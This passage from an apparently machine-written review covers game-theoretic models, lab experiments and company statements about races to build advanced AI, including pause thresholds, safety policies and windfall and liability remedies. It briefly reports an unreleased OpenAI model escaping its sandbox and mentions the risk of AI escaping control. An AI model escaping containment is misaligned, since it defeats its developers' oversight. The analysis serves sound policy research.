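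The same doubt applies to Tan's prediction about warning shots (accidents serious enough to frighten people but not to end the race). Tan expects them to change little, because they only raise the players' estimates of D. But if both players might wait, a bad accident could help by showing each that the other now has more to fear from deploying.

### How far two firms go before they stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good, and each can see and respond to the other's decision. The danger comes from pushing the most advanced technology further, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning money from what they have built.

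A firm in this position compares the percentage gain in profits from further progress with the chance of disaster. If another month of progress would permanently raise its profits by 3 percent and has a 2 percent chance of destroying them, it continues. If the chance of disaster rises to 4 percent, it would rather stop. The size of its profits doesn't affect this choice, because a firm that earns $100 trillion a year has a thousand times as much to gain and to lose from the next step as one that earns $100 billion.

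Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology always ends up between two limits. The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper limit is the point at which a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop too. The firms go no further because either one can stop there knowing that the other will also stop, since it would gain too little from pulling ahead alone. The players in Tan's model cannot influence each other in this way.

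In one example, a year's progress increases the revenue that a firm competes for by about 35 percent. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 20 percent a year and grows by about half each year. If the firms always split the market equally, both stop after one year, with a 22 percent chance of disaster by then. If a firm that is one year ahead would take 73 percent of the market, they stop after between 1.9 and 3.5 years, and the chance of disaster by then is between 44 and 78 percent. Rivalry can therefore more than triple the risk the firms take before they stop.

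### When news of a stop travels slowly

Real companies may take months to find out that a rival has cut back its research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm therefore learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped first loses customers to the other while its own technology stands still, and the danger continues.

In one example of a very dangerous race, each further year of racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster. A firm's own progress raises its profits by 65 percent a year, and its rival's progress cuts them by 22 percent. If both firms stopped at once, each would have future profits worth ten times its current annual profit. Racing until disaster strikes is worth only 1.2 times its annual profit, but stopping alone while a rival that never notices keeps racing is worth even less, at 0.7 times.

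The side that stops first is betting that its rival will notice before a disaster happens. With so much to gain, that bet is worth making even if the rival takes 15 years to notice on average, because there is a small chance it will notice much sooner. If the average is longer than that, racing forever is an equilibrium, and racing forever makes disaster certain. If each year of racing had a 42 percent chance of disaster, the limit under the same formula would be six years.

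In this example, firms can't sustain an endless race when news travels faster, but each would still prefer the other to stop first. They therefore wait each other out and push the technology some way past the upper limit. Fudenberg and Koh show that the overshoot is small when detection is fast, because a firm gains little by holding out for a few more weeks while the danger to both keeps growing.

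### Three levels of trust

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop, perhaps because the rival's leaders don't believe in the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm is either rational or of a type that never stops, and that neither knows the other's type. The outcome depends on how much each firm trusts the other to be rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even if both firms are rational. With intermediate trust, rational firms may either stop together at the start or race for ever, depending on what each expects the other to do. When trust is high, they can still stop together, and an endless race becomes unlikely.

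For the very dangerous race, with an average detection delay of two years, the formulas place the low zone below a 9 percent chance that the rival is rational and the high zone at 17 percent or above. If two rational firms each see a 50 percent chance that the other is rational, the chance that they race forever is at most 4 percent.

These requirements are low because the race is so deadly that even a small chance of ending it is valuable. If each year had a 42 percent chance of disaster, the firms would need at least 44 percent trust before they could stop at all, and the middle zone would disappear. A moderately dangerous race can therefore be harder to stop than an extremely dangerous one.

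A partial improvement in monitoring could break up an informal truce. Suppose each firm in the deadlier race thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news of a stop takes three years on average to reach the other firm, they can agree to stop together. If it takes one year, they can't, because each would rather keep racing until it has seen the other stop. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will follow soon enough.

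### Slowing down without stopping

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. The danger exists only while the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, so firms can avoid it by keeping pace with that research. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is intermediate, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria. If it is high, all firms racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

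The follow-up paper also considers companies that keep their best systems to themselves. A firm that can work in secret for a year can gain a year's lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. How much secrecy the firms can tolerate depends again on the danger.

Suppose safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, a year's progress raises a firm's profits by 65 percent, and a year of its rival's progress cuts them by 26 percent. Suppose also that the firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives the longest period of secrecy at which both firms would still go no faster than safety research.

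| Chance of disaster in a year spent ahead of safety research | Longest secrecy that restraint survives |
|---|---|
| Below 9.5% | None: they race even if everything is visible |
| 11% | About 8 months |
| 18% | About 4½ years |
| Above 22% | Any length |

The profit figures are only illustrative, but they give little reason to hope that companies will restrain themselves. Firms that put the danger at a few percent a year would race, even if they could see everything their rivals did. These firms count only their own lost profits as the harm from a disaster. If they also counted everyone else's losses, they would slow down at lower levels of danger.

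### What a month of delay is worth

Gan asks how much safer a month's delay would have to make the world for a racing lab to accept it. In the model, each lab's research adds its own risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys them all. The lab that leads at the end is likely, but not certain, to win a commercial prize.

Suppose three equal labs will together be worth $3 trillion if they all survive. Half of this is a prize for one winner, and each lab keeps $0.5 trillion whether or not it wins. A one-in-three chance of the $1.5 trillion prize is worth another $0.5 trillion, so each lab's expected stake is $1 trillion.

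If one lab takes an extra month, its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which costs it $25 billion. Receiving its money a month later costs another $2.5 billion, at Gan's discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. The total is 2.75 percent of its stake, so the lab accepts the delay only if the delay lowers the chance of losing everything by at least 2.75 percentage points. But the lab's own research causes only a third of the danger, so its delay would lower the chance that much only if a month's delay by all three labs lowered it by about 8.3 points.

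A common rule delays all three labs together, so none of them loses its place. A month's delay then reduces the value of the prize to each lab by only 0.25 percent, because the prize arrives later. The delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk of disaster by 0.25 percentage points.

The general condition for a racing lab is that a month's delay by everyone must reduce the hazard by at least

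Nr + k(N − 1)p

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and p is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The contest sensitivity, k, is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, k at 0.075 and p at 0.5, the first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent. Gan measures cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe only when both are small.

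Gan then applies this to a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human scientists in every field. The labs choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
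| Three labs, no advantage in arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months the labs would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start. Even 0.06 percent of that is more than all the computing power they began with, so using that share would not be a complete halt. The extra months give safety researchers time to learn before the end of the takeoff, when most of the danger occurs. In the 18-month race, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

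The row for a 12-month delay is perhaps the most relevant to practical politics. A year is a long time for companies to agree to wait, but even with that delay the chance of catastrophe is still close to one half.

### How much depends on the inputs

Gan describes these figures as a scenario, not an estimate. The 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI researchers surveyed about the risk from AI have given median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but they were answering a broader question that did not assume an unrestrained race.

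When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, a racing lab accepts a month's delay if it cuts the hazard by at least 1.7 percent. That is about seven times the cut a common rule requires, compared with 33 times with the higher chance. The common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 3.8 percent. Coordination is still valuable, but the gap between what one lab would do and what all of them would choose together is much smaller.

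In Gan's model, the contest for the prize makes up 94 percent of the gap between the two thresholds of 8.3 and 0.25 percent, and the hazard externality makes up the rest. Gan acknowledges that the racing speed he assumed largely determines this split. He did not measure the contest sensitivity. He assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability research, calculated that a month's delay would then cut the hazard by 8.3 percent, and chose a sensitivity large enough to explain why they refuse that delay. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 percent, so the contest had to supply the other 7.5.

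Anything else that makes labs hurry would therefore appear in the model as competition for the prize. For example, labs may think the danger is smaller than the model assumes. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed were 11.8 percent, labs in the model would spend half their computing on capability research even without a contest. If the heads of AI companies believe the risk is about that low, they could behave exactly as in Gan's race without caring who comes first. Persuading them that the danger is greater might then slow them down as much as changing the prize would.

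It is fairer to compare how far the chance of catastrophe falls when Gan removes each cause in turn: the contest, and each lab's disregard for some of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But if each lab already counted all the danger from its own research, the chance would be 33 percent, and removing the contest would then supply only 39 percent of the improvement. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest supplies 65 percent of the improvement, or 44 percent in the case where full speed carries a 25 percent risk. The two causes reinforce each other because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates needs three times as good a reason to slow down, including when it is hurrying to win the prize.

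Several other simplifications could matter. Each lab chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so a leader can't slow down near the end, when most of the danger arises. Labs earn nothing from customers along the way, although that income could make them more patient or help pay for a faster race. If a full-speed takeoff would last less than about 13 months, no contest sensitivity makes labs settle on the assumed 50 percent. When Gan keeps the original sensitivity, they race even faster. The common rule also serves only the labs' interests, leaving out people who would die in a catastrophe and patients who would benefit from new medicines if AGI arrived sooner.

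### What an unlimited prize would do

In Gan's model, even an unlimited prize doesn't justify unlimited haste, because a catastrophe destroys the prize along with everything else. A larger prize raises both what a lab gains by getting ahead and what it loses if nobody survives.

In the example with three labs, one month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by 1.7 percentage points from 33.3 percent, or by about a twentieth. If the prize were practically the lab's entire stake, the lab would lose about 5 percent of that stake by delaying, whether the prize was $1 trillion or $1,000 trillion. Adding the 0.25 percent for later payment and multiplying by three gives a threshold of 15.75 percent. A larger prize cannot raise the threshold above this level, which is less than twice the original 8.3 percent.

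The table shows the threshold for different prizes, with the contest sensitivity unchanged. Labs can use at most 95 percent of their computing for capability research, because the other 5 percent goes to safety.

| Prize, compared with what each surviving lab keeps anyway | Prize's share of industry value | Hazard cut needed for a month's delay | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
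|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Equal | 0.25 | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |
| 3 times | 0.5 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 9 times | 0.75 | 12% | 95% | 81% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 15.75% | 95% | 81% |

The original prize is three times what each lab would keep anyway. Cutting it to equal that amount lowers the chance of catastrophe by 26 percentage points, while making it unlimited raises the chance by only 6 points. Labs already race as fast as they can when the prize is nine times what each would keep, so increasing it further has no effect.

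The table varies the prize but not what the losers keep. Multiplying both by a thousand would leave the last four columns unchanged. Three labs that expected to share endless growth equally, whatever order they finished in, would be as patient as three labs sharing a modest market. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model behave the same way because they respond only to percentage changes in profit.

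The contest sensitivity has no such ceiling. If a month's head start counted for ten times as much, the threshold would be about 76 percent, and it would keep rising as the contest approached the strict winner-take-all case. Labs would then reject almost any delay, even if the prize were fairly small. In this model, labs become extremely hasty because a small lead decides who wins, not because the prize is large.

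The size of the prize matters more if the winner could survive the disaster and keep the prize. Abraham et al. and Tan treat the disaster as a fixed loss that doesn't grow with the value of AGI. In the two-country game, if being first is worth 80 more than being second, restraint is stable only when the loss exceeds 20. If being first is worth 8,000 more, the loss must exceed 2,000. The division of the prize still matters, because only the difference between first and second place counts, but a large enough difference can outweigh any fixed loss.

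In Tan's example, an AGI worth more than 26.25 would take the players out of the suicide region. The risk would then be worth taking by their own accounting, although one of them would bear much of it and receive nothing. If the follower received 40 percent of the value, leading would beat following only if the AGI were worth more than 6.25, compared with 1.25 when the follower received nothing. With an equal split, neither player would ever gain by going first.

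For the disasters that people fear most, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, how the prize is divided therefore matters more than its size, because the winner would not survive to collect it. But if a developer could expect to survive the disaster, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that cost other people trillions of dollars, a larger prize alone could make the gamble worthwhile.

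## How people, AI models and companies behave in races

In the models so far, players work out their best choice and then make it. To see how less consistent players behave, researchers have run small simulated AI races with people and with language models. Nobody can repeat the real race, so the evidence about companies comes from what their leaders say, what their safety policies allow and when they have slowed down.

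### A race in which players copy success

Both experiments build on a computer model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers need the same number of steps to win a prize. A safe developer takes one step per round and pays a small cost for its precautions. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. A developer that is unsafe only half the time has half the chance of a setback.

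Some players always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Players tend to imitate whoever earns more, so successful strategies spread.

Suppose the prize is far larger than the income from any single round, and unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If everyone is unsafe, races take two thirds as long, so players earn 1.5 times as much per round before counting setbacks. They are better off than if everyone were safe, as long as the chance of a setback is below 33 percent.

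Unsafe play can spread even when the risk is much higher, because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, a safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one, or a quarter on average. An unsafe player gets three quarters on average, and gets it 1.5 times as fast, so safe play earns more only if the chance of a setback is above 78 percent. In general, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of unsafe players relative to safe ones.

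When the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would earn more if all played safe, but unsafe play takes over. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. They argue that when the prize is near, regulation helps only in this zone, because players are careful anyway at higher risks and everyone earns more by rushing at lower risks. But they count only the players' earnings. If a setback also hurt the public, regulation could be worthwhile well below 33 percent.

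Careful strategies also do much better when the race is so long that players care more about their income from each round than about the distant prize. With a setback risk of 60 percent, for example, unsafe players dominate short races, but careful ones do in long races.

### People playing for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the model into a game for people. They recruited players online and paired them with strangers. Each player ran an imaginary company and saw the rival's moves after every round. A safe move took the company one step forward, while an unsafe move took it 1.5 steps and earned a little more straight away.

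After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. The winner could then lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of its moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

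The main analysis covers 338 players. The table shows how often they chose the unsafe move after the first round, and what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race under the game's rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe | Unsafe moves people made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units | 109 units | 64% |
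| 60% | 59 units | 27 units | 103 units | 56% |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units | 99 units | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who were always safe would have earned more than eight times as much as two who were always unsafe. People still chose the unsafe move more than half the time. The reason may be that a single unsafe move in that version carries a risk of only 10 percent and is enough to win the whole prize from a rival who never makes one, as the fourth column shows. The game is strictly winner-take-all, so a lead of half a step wins all 100 units.

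Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. Players were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent. Their willingness to take risks, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, did not predict how often they played unsafe.

The researchers added the 10 percent version later, after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted. Its higher rate of unsafe play was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and risk preference. The adjustment matters because about 69 percent of players in the 10 percent version were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version and 43 percent in the 90 percent version.

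In analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, the best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round. For a player who had just played safe and was about level in the race, it raised the odds of an unsafe move by a factor of about 1.8. That would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe move to about 65 percent.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised a 50 percent chance of an unsafe move to about 57 percent. This result was barely significant, and not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. After making an unsafe move, players who were further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another.

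Earlier experiments with other contests give some independent support, because people often took more risks when they had little chance of winning. But Fernández Domingos and Han did not control the rival's moves or which player fell behind. A player who likes unsafe moves will tend to get ahead and may also provoke the rival, so these patterns do not prove that one move caused the next.

### Language models in the same game

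In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game, several of them small, cheap versions. The models differed far more from one another than the three human groups did. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 17 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time, and people chose it 56 percent of the time.

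Each model also played more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns of play. People showed all 11, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. It chose the unsafe option on almost every move when the maximum risk was 10 percent and on almost none when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano hardly changed its play as the risk changed.

Claude Opus 5 responds sharply to risk, as do the computer players in an updated version of Han's model. When those players strongly favour successful strategies, they act unsafely 99 percent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. To match the human results, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that players hardly favoured successful strategies and often switched strategies at random.

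Adding players did not have a consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. A similar OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, stayed between 84 and 87 percent. These results are only a weak test of the theory that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because earnings per round also changed with the number of players and each model played only ten races for each combination of risk and group size.

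In these larger races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead, which looks like a response to being behind. The pattern reversed when its instructions described the head of its company as keen on risk, with 50 percent in last place and 63 percent in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because the players that were unsafe most often had already moved to the front.

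Changing the instructions' description of the company's head from the most cautious of six versions to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, measured attitude to risk made almost no difference. The models' choices are therefore a poor guide to how people would behave. But they suggest that if a company let an AI model make such decisions, the wording of its instructions could matter more than the state of the race.

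A model may also play without being able to work out its position in the race. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race after a move. The newer models may do much better, but we can't conclude that just because their moves look sensible.

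### Why a private setback differs from a shared disaster

In both experiments, only a winner can suffer a setback. A player who comes second keeps the money from each round, however reckless the winner was. But in a race to AGI, a disaster caused by the winner could also destroy the companies that lost.

It is hard to say whether a shared danger would make people more or less careful. They might take more care because their haste could also hurt a stranger, or less because caution would no longer keep them safe from a reckless rival. Han and colleagues report that sharing the setback leaves the thresholds in their model unchanged, presumably because a player who has lost the race has little left to lose, which would not be true in a real catastrophe.

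The stakes were also tiny. A player who suffered a setback lost a bonus of a few pounds at most and kept a fixed fee of £2. Many people who would gamble with a few pounds would never gamble with their company, let alone their life. Unlike the heads of AI companies, the players also couldn't talk to each other, make a deal or meet the same rival again.

The human experiment shows that people often take risks in a race even when they would both do better by being careful. It is much weaker evidence of how often the head of an AI company would take such risks.

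### What developers say about slowing down

Company leaders often describe their position the way the theory does. Fudenberg and Koh report that at Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the joint pause he and Demis Hassabis both favoured "would be better for the world". In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

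In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

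Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Chinese models are an average of seven months behind, so by his reasoning democracies could slow down by about seven months in total.

These statements are consistent with leaders feeling trapped in a race, but they are weak evidence by themselves. A leader who never intends to slow down can also say he would if everyone else did, since he is unlikely to have to prove it.

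### Safety policies that allow for rivals

Written policies are more informative because they commit a company to something specific. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 describes the safeguards its most dangerous models must have, but allows the company to adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

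Such a clause makes sense for some dangers. If anyone can already download a model that helps criminals break into computers, a second company adds little safety by making its own model refuse to help. The case for the clause is much weaker for an AI that could escape its developer's control, because a second such AI adds another chance of disaster even if a rival has already released the first.

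Anthropic's policy used to contain a similar clause. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped a commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the world could end up less safe.

OpenAI's clause resembles the strategy in Han's model that starts safe and then copies the opponent. Two companies that follow this strategy can stay safe indefinitely. But with five or six companies, one reckless release could give all the others a reason to relax their safeguards. A company might also misjudge what a rival has done, since it can't see all of the rival's precautions.

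### Shorter tests and delayed training

The best-known report of competition reducing safety work is the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025). According to the article, OpenAI gave staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, whereas earlier tests had taken months. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release new models quickly. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

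Both explanations could be true. Automated tests can check thousands of answers in an afternoon, though they may miss a problem that nobody thought to look for. Ordinary product deadlines can also shorten testing, even in industries without a race. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare how long a company tests its models when a rival is about to launch and when none is.

OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The company did not wait for its rivals to stop. The pause is some evidence against Tan's prediction that warning shots would change little.

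OpenAI kept competing despite the pause. By September 11 it had launched a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, and Altman was discussing a joint voluntary pause with other labs, as Siddiqui (2026) describes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A pause in training mostly delays future models, so a company can keep selling the models it has already trained.

Anthropic's delay is a clearer case because no accident forced it. At the end of November, Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the delay would give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment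 and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Anthropic slowed down nine months after it dropped its promise to stop if its safeguards fell short. A company can slow down without a binding commitment, but then its rivals can't know whether it will do so again.

### Sincere, self-serving or short of chips?

Critics had accused the companies of self-interest well before Anthropic announced its delay. In September, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. A shared limit on the pace of AI development could benefit the leading companies by making it harder for others to overtake them.

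They also had a political motive. The September statements came 51 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were demanding action on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. As Berkowitz points out, publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

The companies may also have had financial reasons. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that an expensive race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because so many people were using Astra. A company short of computing power can use the chips it saves on training to serve customers.

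Anthropic may have benefited in the same way, because it had been renting expensive computing capacity at short notice. Better security also protects the company's most valuable property from theft. With these benefits, Anthropic gave up less by delaying than it seems, though they don't prove that its stated reasons were false.

The delay still puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By Gan's figures, a racing lab loses 2.75 percent of its stake for each month of delay, or about 4 percent over six weeks. The true loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

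A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, which is harder to explain as a response to a chip shortage. Together, these steps partly meet Sacks's challenge and are better evidence of sincerity than any of the September statements.

They are also small compared with the danger that Amodei describes. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. Lifland quotes Amodei as calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This seems to conflict with Amodei's answer at Davos, unless he means a pause that China would not join.

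Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence and so encourages others to race. Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that companies can copy good behaviour too. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually become more interested in those practices. This is Anthropic's own account, and it covers only practices that help with hiring. It would be much harder to get rivals to copy a long delay that lost a company its customers.

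One company's refusal to slow down did not stop a rival from delaying by six weeks. Meta's Muse models reached the frontier in October, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, favours faster development, but Anthropic's delay still began the following month. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, took Meta's progress and Zuckerberg's stance as the end of any hope of a coordinated slowdown, because one company that refuses can ruin it for everyone. Such a refusal could still prevent a delay long enough to cost a rival its place in the race.

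## Rules and contracts that would weaken the incentive to race

A developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Laws and contracts could shrink the winner's prize, so that a developer gives up less by slowing down, or charge developers for the danger they create, so that rushing costs them more. They could also hold every developer to the same pace or reduce the number of developers in the race. Most proposals do only one of these things, and each leaves some reason to race.

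### Sharing the prize

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a contract in which AI companies promise to donate much of any extremely large profit to good causes. They wanted to spread the benefits of AI, not to slow the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model of teams that trade safety for speed, to examine whether it would also make the race safer.

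The result depends on how much of the prize the winner gives away and on how companies view the donation. Donation enmity measures that view on a scale from 0, where a company likes the donation as much as winning the money itself, to 1, where it dislikes the donation as much as a disaster.

In the earlier example, two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.6, and the stronger team wins with a 50 percent chance of disaster. Suppose both teams also have a donation enmity of 0.4. If the winner must give away half the prize, the stronger team cuts the chance of disaster to 20 percent. If the winner must give away 62.5 percent, the stronger team takes every precaution. The weaker team has less to gain by overtaking, so the stronger team no longer needs to cut corners to stay ahead.

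Both teams are better off. The stronger team's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75 because the prize is now safe, and the team keeps part of it and places some value on the rest. The weaker team's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.525.

Companies are most willing to sign when the race is most dangerous. In a two-company race with a 23 percent chance of disaster, they would pledge the whole prize in advance if their donation enmity was below about 0.4. In a five-company race with an 83 percent chance of disaster, they would pledge it at almost any level of donation enmity, up to 0.97, because they have so little to lose. But a leader far enough ahead to be perfectly safe anyway has no reason to sign.

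A company might prefer to keep its own profits while the others sign. To prevent this, the contract could be written to take effect only once every competitor had joined. But that would give each of them a veto, including companies that want to go faster and Chinese developers under no pressure to sign.

Enforcement is harder still, because a company with AGI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* partly addresses this worry by showing that companies would rarely want to leave the contract as they learned who was ahead. But that result applies to companies still in the race, which need their rivals to hold back. Once a company has won, it no longer needs this and could keep the money. If its rivals expect that, the contract won't give them a reason to hold back.

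Tan calculates the share the runner-up would have to receive to keep anyone from deploying AGI too early. It is (1 − q)D/(I + 2(1 − q)D), where q is the chance that AGI works, D is each player's loss in a disaster and I is the cost of deployment. If q is 0.8 and I is 1, the runner-up needs 47.6 percent when D is 50 and 49.75 percent when D is 500.

The split must be almost equal because the threat is so much larger than the cost of deployment. Even if the runner-up received 40 percent, the players would deploy far too early. Tan has countries in mind, and it is hard to picture the United States and China agreeing to split AGI's value equally. A donation to charity wouldn't have the same effect unless the loser valued the charity's work as highly as its own income.

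From 2019, OpenAI limited its own prize by capping what investors could earn. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times their money, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and OpenAI promised anything above the cap to its controlling non-profit. It dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025 and gave investors ordinary shares. In May of that year, Sam Altman had told staff that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

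OpenAI's cap on investor returns applied only to OpenAI, so it made the company less attractive to investors without changing what its rivals stood to win. OpenAI also dropped the cap before it had any profits to hand over. This is only one case, but it suggests that a voluntary promise to share a distant windfall may not last until the windfall arrives.

A government could also reduce the advantage of arriving first without restricting profits. In Gan's model, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5. If customers could switch to a later model easily enough to halve the contest sensitivity, the same head start would multiply the odds by only 1.6, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. Rules that made it easier to move data and software between AIs might help. But Gan doesn't model such rules, and nobody knows how much they would reduce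 the sensitivity.

### Making a disaster cost more

Tan's other remedy would require a developer to deposit money with an independent custodian or in a catastrophe bond before deploying AGI. The developer would forfeit the money if it deployed a system that no independent body had certified as safe. It would have to pay in advance because nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

Only the leader pays the deposit, so it doesn't cancel out when a player compares leading with following, as the loss from a disaster does. Tan finds that the deposit should be twice the loss to each player. With a loss of 50, a deposit of 100 raises the value at which leading beats following from 1.25 to 26.25, so AGI arrives only when the two players together expect to gain. A deposit of 10 raises it to just 3.75.

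These figures assume that the leader forfeits the deposit only if its AGI goes wrong, which has a 20 percent chance. Tan's description is stricter, since a developer that deploys without a certificate loses the deposit whatever happens. By the same arithmetic, a deposit of 20 would then be enough to deter uncertified deployment. But a developer with a certificate would not risk its deposit, so safety would depend on how well the certifier could judge an AGI.

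The usual objection to liability is that no company could pay for a catastrophe. Tan accepts that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and expects liability to work best for disasters that people would survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. But if such a disaster would cost each of two developers $100 billion, the deposit would be $200 billion, nearly three years of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter rate.

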